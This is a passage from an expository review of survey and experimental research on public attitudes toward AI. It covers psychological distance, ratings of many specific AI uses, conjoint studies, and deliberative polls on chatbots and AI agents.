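Even the effect of time would barely change approval. An extra 0.32 abstract choices out of 19 is an increase of 1.7 percentage points. If λ in the formula changed by the same amount, and someone liked the purpose of a use 50 points more than its details, approval would change by less than 1 point. Choices between descriptions of household tasks are only a rough guide to how people weigh the purposes and details of AI. But they would have to understate the effect enormously for distance to explain the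 16-point drop for human resources in the European survey.

### Driverless buses, persuasive machines and imagined futures

*If It Concerns Me* (Schandl, Lermer and Hudecek, 2024) tested the effect of psychological distance in one use of AI, driverless buses. The 2,114 participants imagined a bus journey that varied in three ways: whether the passenger was the participant or an average person, whether the bus was driverless or ordinary, and whether the journey took place today or in ten years. The study then measured intention to use the bus.

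Intention to take the bus was higher when participants imagined the average person than when they imagined themselves, and the effect of time depended on which of the two they had imagined. The pattern was similar for ordinary buses, and Schandl and colleagues concluded that distance affects how people think about taking buses in general. Without that comparison, the effect would have looked specific to AI. Perhaps people assume that others are keener on buses than they are themselves.

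The experiment also found higher intention to use driverless buses than ordinary ones, which is a little surprising because many people distrust the technology. It does not show whether greater detail raises or lowers support, because the researchers did not vary the amount of detail. They still advise bus companies to present driverless vehicles as close in time and to give concrete information about them. The advice about information may be good, but it comes more from construal-level theory than from their results.

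The comparison with ordinary buses would be useful in other research on AI. If people are more willing to accept AI screening for "applicants" than for themselves, a researcher needs to know whether the same is true of screening by a human recruiter, because most people would probably prefer to avoid being screened by either.

Kim and Duhachek's *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020) applies the theory to AI as a source of advice. They argued that people don't credit machines with goals of their own, so they think more about how a machine does something than why. If so, a message from AI should be more persuasive when it focuses on concrete steps. A health app, for example, might do better to explain how to apply sunscreen than why to protect one's skin. Across several studies with 1,668 participants in total, concrete messages from artificial agents were more effective than abstract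 ones.

This finding complicates the idea that people think abstractly about AI until a question names a use. If AI itself makes people think about means, they may already be thinking concretely when they answer a general question. However, the participants were reacting to a particular artificial agent that was trying to persuade them, while someone answering a general question hears only the word "AI". The result also depended on how much the agent could learn on its own, because people don't expect machines to learn. Kim and Duhachek's studies predate ChatGPT, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may attribute more goals to AI than the participants did.

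More recent experiments used AI to make other subjects seem closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances, begins a story about an event in their own lives and suggests phrases while they finish it. In an experiment on US science funding with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Participants in a second experiment, with 894 people, wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day.

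Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
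| How close the risk felt | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies against the risk | Read an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies against the risk | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing the stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support changed much more for satellite security. Making a risk feel closer therefore does not reliably change what people think should be done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's views on science funding were already more settled. News outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellite security in the previous two years, and writing the stories had larger effects on both closeness and support among people who knew little about the topic.

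If the same is true of AI, making a use feel closer would matter most where people have barely formed an opinion. Few people have thought much about AI in parole decisions, so a vivid story about it might change their answers more than a story about chatbots would. The experiments didn't test this, because they used AI as a writing tool and not as the subject.

Participants also learned facts as they wrote the stories, for example that card payments and navigation can depend on satellites, so the stories changed more than distance. Learning that an attack could stop you from buying food is a good reason to support better security, whether or not the attack feels close. The statistical analysis suggested that closeness accounted for part of the change in support, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not assign closeness separately from the rest of the story, so they could not establish that it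 was the cause.

Concrete details sometimes caused problems. Some participants found the 14-month wait hard to believe, and others focused so much on their own medical problem that they paid less attention to science funding as a policy. A pollster who described an AI hiring system through one applicant's bad experience could have similar problems. Respondents might doubt that the story was typical, or feel sorry for the applicant without deciding whether employers should be allowed to use such systems.

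### Thinking concretely without distance

Distance could also change approval without making people think more abstractly. Trope and Liberman discuss an older hypothesis that drawbacks lose influence with distance faster than benefits do. For example, having guests to stay sounds delightful months in advance, and the inconvenience becomes clear only as the visit gets closer. If so, support for a use of AI would drop as that use got closer, even if people had thought about the same purposes and details all along. But in experiments with money, people discount future losses less steeply than future gains, which suggests the opposite pattern.

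The remaining possibility is that naming a use makes people think concretely just by adding details, and that this changes their judgment. The failed replications don't rule this out, because they tested whether distance changes thinking, not whether thinking changes approval. People can shift between abstract and concrete thinking when asked to, with a difference of 1.42 standard deviations on the Behavior Identification Form.

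The shift has a less predictable effect on their opinions, at least in research on moral judgment. Gong and Medin found in 2012 that people made more extreme moral judgments after answering questions about how to do things than after answering questions about why. They had expected to confirm earlier work by Eyal, Liberman and Trope, and *A Clearer Picture of How Moral Judgment Is Influenced by the How/Why* describes the two sets of results as apparently conflicting. Žeželj and Jokić tried to replicate both in 2014, with mixed results.

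In reply, Eyal, Liberman and Trope proposed in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances* that asking why someone did wrong can make people think of excuses. The particular reasons that came to mind would then make their judgment milder. Asking why a company uses AI to screen applicants could likewise remind one person of fairer hiring and another of cutting costs.

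The details in a question that names a use can also favour either side. A question might describe a hiring system that rejects applicants automatically, or one in which a person reviews every rejection. Both descriptions are concrete and could apply to the respondent's own employer next month, but they would probably get very different answers. In Langer's second experiment, fairness ratings similarly differed between two concrete decisions at work.

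## Studies that rate many uses of AI side by side

People may like some uses of AI more than others, regardless of how near or distant those uses seem. Langer's experiment compared only two decisions at work, too few to show what makes people welcome a use. Other researchers have asked people to rate dozens of uses on one scale, and their results leave little doubt that the use itself strongly affects the ratings.

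### One hundred applications

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Half are personal, such as relying on AI for spiritual guidance, and half are for organisations, such as using AI to decide employees' pay. Twenty of the 100 concern the treatment of AI itself, such as being rude to a voice assistant.

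The 589 participants resembled the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each rated 12 applications drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational half, so each application received about 70 ratings. Participants first reported their experience of the applications. They then marked whether each one was risky, created benefit to someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, ticking all that applied. Finally, they rated how acceptable each application was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

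The averages ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

| Use of AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Drafting emails and summarising meetings at work | 5.88 |
| Creating employees' work schedules | 5.70 |
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 |
| Discovering drugs | 4.89 |
| Monitoring employees' productivity | 4.56 |
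| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 |
| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 |
| Surgery by a robot without a doctor present | 1.90 |
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 |

The order is much like the one in Pew's 2025 survey, with fraud detection and new medicines well above religious advice. But ratings varied widely within a single sector. Scheduling and hiring, both part of human resources, are 3 points apart on a scale that spans only 6. The Europeans who rated AI in "human resources" in 2021 could therefore have been judging very different uses.

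### Predicting which uses people accept

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the five qualities could predict how acceptable an application would be. Using leave-one-out prediction, they set one application aside, estimated from the other 99 how each quality relates to acceptability, and then predicted the missing rating from the qualities that people had ticked for that application. They repeated this for all 100 applications, so no prediction relied on the rating it was meant to predict.

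The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings, meaning that their squared errors added up to less than a tenth of what they would have been if every prediction had been the overall average. Before collecting the data, the researchers had set 50% as the threshold for success.

For the 40 uses by organisations, the best-fitting formula was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

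Each word in the formula stands for the share of people who ticked that quality, from 0 to 1. The formula gives 2.72 for hiring without human review and 5.71 for work schedules, almost exactly the actual averages. Both uses helped to determine the formula, so these results only illustrate how it works and don't test it. The table shows how much each quality contributes to the difference between the two values.

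| Quality | Ticked for hiring | Ticked for scheduling | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural | 51% | 15% | 0.94 points |
| Risky | 64% | 13% | 0.84 points |
| Dishonest | 27% | 5% | 0.50 points |
| Beneficial | 45% | 83% | 0.40 points |
| Reduces accountability | 68% | 37% | 0.31 points |

It is odd that unnaturalness contributes most, since having a human recruiter read CVs isn't very natural either. Some people may have ticked "unnatural" to express an unease that none of the other words described.

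With risk and benefit as the only predictors, the figure dropped from 91.4% to 69.6%. Those two predictors don't capture perceived dishonesty, for example. Participants saw similar risk and benefit in having AI answer social invitations and in having it make a dating profile more attractive, but 84% called the dating profile use dishonest, compared with 29% for the invitations. They also rated the dating profile use less acceptable, at 3.23 compared with 4.43 for the invitations.

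The 91.4% is probably too high, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability a few minutes apart. Someone who already disliked the idea of AI judges might tick "risky" and "dishonest" to match. Eriksson and colleagues therefore tried a stricter measure. For each application, they scored the qualities separately among people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then weighted the two groups equally, so that an application couldn't look risky just because it had more opponents than supporters. On this measure, the qualities accounted for 46.6% of the variance.

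That figure probably errs in the other direction. If people reject robot surgery because they think it is risky, the correction removes part of the effect being measured. Presumably very few people found AI control of nuclear weapons acceptable, so half of the measure for such applications depends on a few answers. The true figure may well lie between 46.6% and 91.4%.

Supporters and opponents agreed fairly well about which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Telling people that a use is beneficial may therefore persuade mainly those who already accept it.

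Predicting an average is also much easier than predicting what one person will answer. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual judgments. The rest came from some people being more accepting than others, personal reactions to particular applications, and noise. Much of this variation cancels out in an average of 70 ratings. A company could use a formula that captures 91.4% of the differences between averages to guess which product will meet objections, but not which customers will object. The formula would capture only about a third of the variance in individual answers (0.914 × 0.367 ≈ 0.34).

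### Risks and benefits in Germany

Eriksson and colleagues built on *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for which Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variance in how positively people rated the statements on average.

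The most likely reason for the higher figure is that the two questions were so similar. Participants rated each statement from useful to useless and from positive to negative, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90. Asking whether an action is acceptable leaves more room for objections unrelated to usefulness. Many of the German statements also described outcomes instead of uses. The most disliked statement was that criminals would misuse AI, which people would dislike whatever they thought of AI in general.

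On average, people rated the 71 statements somewhat negatively (−19.7%, where 0 is neutral), though they welcomed AI that improves health (+23.8%) or helps with their own tasks (+17.6%). The second most popular statement was that AI would serve as a conversation partner in elderly care. In the American study, relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent scored only 2.82 out of 7. The two studies used different countries and scales, but they also described different kinds of care. The American description included personal hygiene and put the robot in charge of the care.

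Brauner and colleagues also asked how likely each development was. Perceived likelihood had almost no correlation with how positively people rated the developments (0.05). In construal-level theory, unlikely events are psychologically distant, so this is further but weak evidence against a large role for distance. It is weak because it compares different developments and can't show whether opinion of any one of them would change if it seemed more likely.

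### The reasons people give

*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether AI systems for particular purposes should be developed, why, and what would change their minds. Such follow-up questions can show how people reach a judgment, which ticked boxes don't. One group judged five systems that would do a person's job, and the other judged five that would help with the user's own health.

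When the average scores are converted to percentages, 84% of answers favoured developing the health systems and 59% favoured developing the professional ones. Support ranged from 93% for a system that plans nutritious meals to 38% for an AI elementary school teacher. People may have disliked the idea of replacing workers, since none of the health systems was described as taking over a job. Some people also supported developing systems they would not use themselves. About 63% thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, but only 46% would use its service.

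Most people reasoned about benefits and drawbacks, for example that a system would save time or give more people access to medical advice. Others applied a rule, such as that children need a human teacher whatever the results. Rule-based reasons were most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%), the two systems with the least support. Mun and colleagues used a language model to sort the answers, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to almost perfect, depending on the category.

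The reason for a low rating affects how firm it is. Someone who rejects an AI lawyer because it makes mistakes may accept a more accurate one, but someone who thinks a defendant is owed a human advocate won't. When participants described what would change their minds, 53% mentioned how well the system worked, 42% its effects on society and 32% how people would use it. One participant would accept AI in interviews for government benefits if it read and screened applications but did not decide on them. Like the conditional supporters of wind farms, such a person could answer a poll either way, depending on what they assumed about the system.

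### How much one detail can change

Many people accept AI in a serious task only if a human makes the decision. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of Americans thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Agreement with this principle doesn't show how far support for a particular weapon would fall if no human had to authorise its use.

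Human involvement may also explain part of the spread in ratings across the American list of 100. Twelve of its uses specify that no human reviews, supervises or takes part. Their average acceptability is 2.90, compared with 3.62 for the other 68 uses (leaving out the 20 items on the treatment of AI). Customer service, at 5.12, was the only one of the twelve that people accepted. But the twelve also include surgery, sentencing and passenger flights, which would worry people more than most uses even with a human involved. To isolate the effect of human involvement, researchers have to vary it while keeping the use the same.

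A conjoint experiment measures the effects of several details at once. Researchers build each scenario from randomly drawn features, ask people to rate it, and compare the ratings of scenarios that have a given feature with the ratings of those that don't. Because the other features vary at random, they balance out between the two groups. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 1,008 Americans in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Each scenario combined one of five areas (driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and moderating social media) with a level of autonomy, a level of accuracy and a regulator, for 135 possible combinations.

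| Change in the scenario | Change in support (five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 85% | +0.39 |
| Police surveillance instead of driverless cars | +0.15 |
| Full autonomy instead of human control | −0.13 |
| Shared control instead of human control | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Government regulation instead of regulation by users | +0.04 (not significant) |

Removing human control lowered support by only about 3% of the length of the scale, which is surprisingly little given that 79% want a human to make the final decision on lethal force. But only one of the five areas, armed drones, involved lethal force, and people have less reason to dwell on any one feature when a scenario has four. Respondents may also have read quickly. Together, the four features accounted for about 2% of the variance in individual support. In Eriksson's study, which covered applications ranging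 from grocery orders to nuclear weapons, differences between applications accounted for 36.7%.

Kreps and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each use. Support was higher than trust in all five areas, and the difference was largest for police surveillance, at 5.9% of the length of the scale. They call this a trust paradox, but the difference is small and not obviously paradoxical, since someone can distrust a surveillance system and still prefer it to unsolved crimes. Because support was higher than trust, a gap calculated by comparing a general question about trust with questions about support for named uses would be slightly too positive.

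Support also depends on a system's purpose. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* found high agreement with police using the technology to search for missing persons or people who had committed a crime, but not to track citizens. Agreement was higher than in an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute survey, which covered facial recognition in all sectors, including schools and workplaces. The researchers think their more specific questions are the likely reason. If they are right, support rose as the question narrowed, though two separate surveys can differ for many other reasons.

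In medical diagnosis, details such as the AI's role and the patient's choice can lead to conflicting headlines. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes two American studies from 2020. In one, 264 visitors to a state fair trusted diagnoses by AI and by doctors almost equally. In the other, people trusted doctors more, especially when AI was the main diagnostic tool, but their trust in AI rose sharply when researchers let them choose between the two and nudged them towards AI. A poll question about "AI reading scans" leaves out both the AI's role and the patient's choice.

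### Experience and acceptance

In Eriksson's study, people with more experience of AI tended to find more of its uses acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22. Those with more experience of a specific application also tended to find that application more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. The best-known applications were among the most accepted. Mun and colleagues likewise found more acceptance among people who often used generative AI, but less among those who knew more about AI ethics.

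None of this shows that experience causes acceptance. People try things they already like, and companies may avoid introducing uses that their customers would hate. Age could also produce a correlation, because Brauner and colleagues found that older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI, and older people may also use it less. The correlation is weaker for uses by organisations, which fits the idea that people try what they already like, since few job applicants choose whether a computer screens them. This weaker correlation is still positive, so experience may have some effect of its own. But confidence stayed flat in the Rutgers series, which suggests that the effect is not large.

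An experiment can avoid the problem of choice. In *Artificial fairness?*, about 640 people read about a police decision made by either an officer or an algorithm. Those who read about the algorithm were then more supportive of police using algorithms, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and more so if its decision had turned out well. The effect is small, and it came from reading one story, which is very different from being stopped by the police on an algorithm's advice.

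### Comparing the ratings with AI in general

Eriksson, Brauner and Mun did not include a matching general question, so their studies can't show whether naming a use raises or lowers support. But the American ratings show how large the composition effect could be, even if nobody judged a use differently once a question named it. Acceptability averaged 3.51 across the 80 uses. Participants had the most experience with customer service, office tasks and improving their own writing, and these three uses averaged 5.40. If everyone pictured those three on hearing "AI", general support would be 5.40 and the gap would be −1.9 points. If everyone pictured AI launching nuclear bombs, general support would be 1.31 and the gap would be +2.2 points.

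Two other American studies did ask about AI in general. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 adults in May 2021. Respondents answered five questions about AI as a whole, including whether they supported its use, and then the same questions about three of six uses: predictive policing, automating work, medical diagnosis, driverless cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons.

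Public support was largely similar across the six uses, which is surprising given the wide range in Eriksson's study. Each use came with one argument for it and one against, which may have pulled answers towards the middle. The uses were also broad, so answers from people who pictured good versions of AI in policing could have cancelled out answers from people who pictured bad ones. In a second sample, 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI distinguished between the uses much more sharply. The public may therefore have had less knowledge to base their answers on, as the explanation based on thinly formed opinions would suggest.

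Similar averages also hid differences between groups. Older and more conservative people were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Naming either use could therefore raise support in one part of the population and lower it in another. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues introduced AI in general with a neutral definition and a list of mostly everyday applications, such as blocking spam, but introduced each specific use with both a benefit and a warning. Any difference in support could come from these arguments rather than from naming the use.

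The second experiment by Kreps and colleagues comes closest to a split ballot comparing general and named uses. A control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Six other groups read about armed drones, driverless cars or social media moderation, with AI either enhancing human judgment or replacing it. Support was lower for every named use than in the control group. The largest drop, about 18%, was for AI that replaces human judgment in moderating social media.

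This is better evidence of a drop than the polls provide, because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read. But the researchers chose these three uses because they were hotly debated, and a list that included uses such as work schedules and fraud detection might have produced a rise. All participants had also just rated scenarios about the same technologies in the conjoint experiment, so the control group may have had drones and driverless cars in mind when they judged AI in general. Nobody asked them what they were picturing, so the experiment can't separate the composition effect from the re-evaluation effect.

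## Deliberative polls: opinion after information and discussion

The students in O'Shaughnessy's survey may have distinguished between uses more sharply than the public because more of them had firm opinions. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) is the classic argument that many survey answers are improvised. Converse studied a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1960 answers matched their 1956 answers about as closely as they matched their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match with 1956 would have been weaker. Converse concluded that a minority had a stable opinion and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

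John Zaller gave a milder account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold both favourable and unfavourable considerations about an issue, and answer from whichever are on their minds at the time. Their answers can therefore change from day to day without being random.

If the gap exists because people improvise their answers, answers to general questions should change most after people learn about AI and discuss it, because those questions specify the least. They should also end up closer to answers about named uses. This prediction is uncertain because few people have thought about AI in parole decisions, so opinions of that use may be even less settled than opinions of AI as a whole. Random answers can also cancel out, so the percentages can stay the same even when many individuals switch sides.

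Two recent experiments suggest how unsettled opinions are. In the first, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans, divided into groups, read a neutral summary of one of three policies and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. One policy was live facial recognition by police in public places, and the others did not involve AI. A third of the groups then watched an unrelated seven-minute video and rated the policy again. In those groups, 17.4% of people changed their rating, and 6.4% moved between supporting, opposing and neutral. Most could presumably remember their first rating, so answers given weeks apart would probably differ more.

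The second, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Answers to questions about AI chatbots changed by an average of 1.30 points on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 0.94 for questions about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Some of that change is the kind of drift that Li and colleagues observed, but answers can also be expected to drift more on a subject that people have thought about less.

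### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll can test whether opinions change when people have the chance to think. It measures opinion but does not itself explain why answers to general questions about AI differ from answers to questions that name a specific use. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and it has six parts.

1. Pollsters recruit a random sample of the population and survey its members.
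2. Organisers give the members briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with different views check the materials for balance.
3. The members discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator shares out speaking time and encourages quiet people to contribute, but does not ask the group for a verdict.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
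5. The members answer the first survey again, individually.
6. A control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

Participants' opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation, such as a news story or having answered the questions before. Researchers therefore subtract the control group's change from the participants' change to estimate the effect of deliberation.

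Citizens' assemblies also bring together randomly selected people to learn and discuss, but they end with recommendations to policymakers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives the Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage and the French convention on climate change as examples. Recommendations show what members could agree on. Without surveys before and after, an assembly on AI would offer little evidence about whether members' opinion of AI in general changed more than their opinion of its specific uses.

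### How much opinions changed on other subjects

The best-known American case is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report large changes in views on some of the most partisan proposals. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government investment for children, fell from 62% to 21%. A control group that answered the same questions showed no changes that large.

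The typical change is much smaller. Hewitt and colleagues examined 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including this one. On average, the difference between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, a figure that doesn't subtract changes in the control groups. Americans had argued about immigration for years before 2019, so a large change after deliberation doesn't prove that people had no opinion beforehand. They may have had a firm opinion and then heard a good argument against it.

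### Chatbots in four countries, 2023

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who met by video over a weekend, and of 1,108 people in control groups. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after the weekend.

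| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
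| Chatbots should be able to use emotional cues to offer support, if the user is informed | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |

General opinion of AI improved in all four countries, but in the United States the share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, from 57.3% to 69.0%. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so first-hand experience may explain some of the improvement. The control-group comparisons cover the proposals but not general opinion, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the forum.

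General answers did not move most, although the theory of improvised answers had predicted that they would. Across 36 questions about particular proposals, the share of Americans in favour changed by an average of 6.0 points in one direction or the other, compared with 4.6 points for the general question. The general answer also moved slightly less than the average proposal in Brazil and Germany. Spain was the only country where it moved more (8.8 points against 6.7). Chance alone would move support for each proposal by a couple of points, so it is safer to conclude that general and specific answers moved by similar amounts.

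The "don't know" answers show clearer signs of unformed opinion. The largest increase in American support, from 42.7% to 58.3%, was for a proposal that chatbots with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role. Opposition fell by less than 3 points, while the share who did not know fell from 23.5% to 12.9%. Most of the new support therefore seems to have come from people who started with no opinion rather than from opponents.

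Most of the proposals were rules for chatbots, not uses of them, so they are a poor match for the named uses in ordinary polls. Romance is the closest match. The romance figure was lower than the general figure, and after deliberation the difference grew from 12.7 to 17.8 points in the United States, from 40.0 to 44.0 in Brazil and from 35.7 to 37.4 in Spain, but shrank from 30.7 to 23.8 in Germany. The questions are too different to measure the gap between general and specific answers, but there is no sign in these figures that deliberation generally brings the two closer together.

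Deliberation made people distinguish more between versions of the same use. Before the weekend, Americans were 23.6 points more favourable to chatbots using past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them than if users were not informed. Afterwards the difference was 44.0 points, and it grew in the other three countries too. In the American control group, which rated the same two proposals on a 0–10 scale, the difference grew only about a quarter as much as it did among participants. Like O'Shaughnessy's students, people who learned more about AI became more particular about it. If learning usually has this effect, a single figure for general support describes informed opinion less well than uninformed opinion.

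The control groups also show that some of the change in opinion was not due to deliberation. American participants' support for using past conversations without telling users fell by 0.97 points on the 0–10 scale, but it also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so only about 0.60 points of the drop can be attributed to the forum. Chang and colleagues made 144 such comparisons, one for each of 36 questions in each country. Thirty were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Only four of the 30 were American, but with 393 participants and 238 controls, the American comparisons could easily have missed small changes.

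### AI agents, 2024 and 2025

A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. Participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports another 1,033 people in the control groups.

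General opinion again improved. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants' sense of AI's benefits rose sharply in several countries. Opinions of particular uses moved in both directions. More participants agreed that agents help people become more creative, but fewer agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI. The year before, agreement with a similar statement about loneliness had risen in all four countries, by 0.1 to 10.6 points. The two forums covered different countries and products, but the contrast suggests that deliberation does not inherently tend to make people more favourable to a given use.

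Support also depended on whether people would stay in control. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) describes a national deliberative poll on the same themes, in which 271 people completed the survey after deliberating. Approval of letting users select and update what an AI system remembers rose by 17.9%, the largest increase for any proposal. Support fell for agents that would act on their own without being transparent about it. If general opinion of AI in India improved as it did elsewhere, the gap between that opinion and support for these agents widened.

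In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Microsoft, PayPal and Meta. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

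Neither account of the 2025 forum gives percentages or a general rating of AI, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed. Participants' openness to riskier uses may not have been a change of mind, because some may have been conditional supporters all along.

### Hiring, housing and the police

The forums with companies mostly covered products that people choose to use. Two other projects come closer to the uses that worry people in ordinary polls.

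The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about people. In the poll, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. Chance could easily produce a 9-point difference between two groups the size of the national ones, so only large effects would be distinguishable from chance.

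The poll also asked about regulation, so its results are hard to translate into support for a use. A person might back strict rules for AI in hiring because they distrust it, or because the rules would make them comfortable with it. Even a large change in support for regulation would therefore not show whether opinion of AI in hiring had moved closer to opinion of AI in general.

The experiment by Li and colleagues measured support for a specific use, live facial recognition by police. After people discussed it briefly in groups of three, their opposition rose by an average of 0.34 points on the seven-point scale. They had read the policy summary before giving their first rating, so the briefing alone could not have caused the change. However, every group held a discussion, so there was no comparison with people who rated the policy twice without discussing it.

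Support for facial recognition fell in this experiment, while general opinion of AI had become more favourable in the Stanford forums. If both happened in the same people, support for this use would fall further behind support for AI in general. But the drop in support for facial recognition may have had little to do with AI, because support for work requirements in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, fell by almost the same amount (0.33 points).

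### Do the briefings and the groups decide the result?

Organisers choose which facts and arguments go in the briefing, so they could sway opinion without intending to. The experiments on question wording suggest this danger is real, since reading several pages about AI's risks changed people's views far more than a change of label did. To guard against this, Fishkin has outsiders check the materials and lets participants question experts who disagree. Reviewers for the 2025 forum on agents included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group.

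Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence that the results don't depend entirely on the event. Their participants discussed the same proposals with a chatbot, without group discussion or an expert panel, and average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This pattern held for both the AI proposals and the others, but did not appear among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel. The same arguments may persuade people in any setting. But the chatbots may have learned from published accounts of the polls, and arguments used in both settings can be biased in the same way.

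The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), arguing that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. Members hear more arguments for the popular side, and some adjust their views to be liked. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had small groups of residents from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups in both cities moved further toward the side they already favored.

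Defenders of deliberative polls reply that Sunstein's groups were made up of like-minded people, had no balanced briefing or moderator, and had to reach a joint verdict. A deliberative poll mixes people at random and has them answer individually. Some evidence supports this reply. Across the four polls that Hewitt and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points, meaning people's views moved slightly closer together. Opinions also converged in the groups that Li and colleagues studied, most of which included both supporters and opponents.

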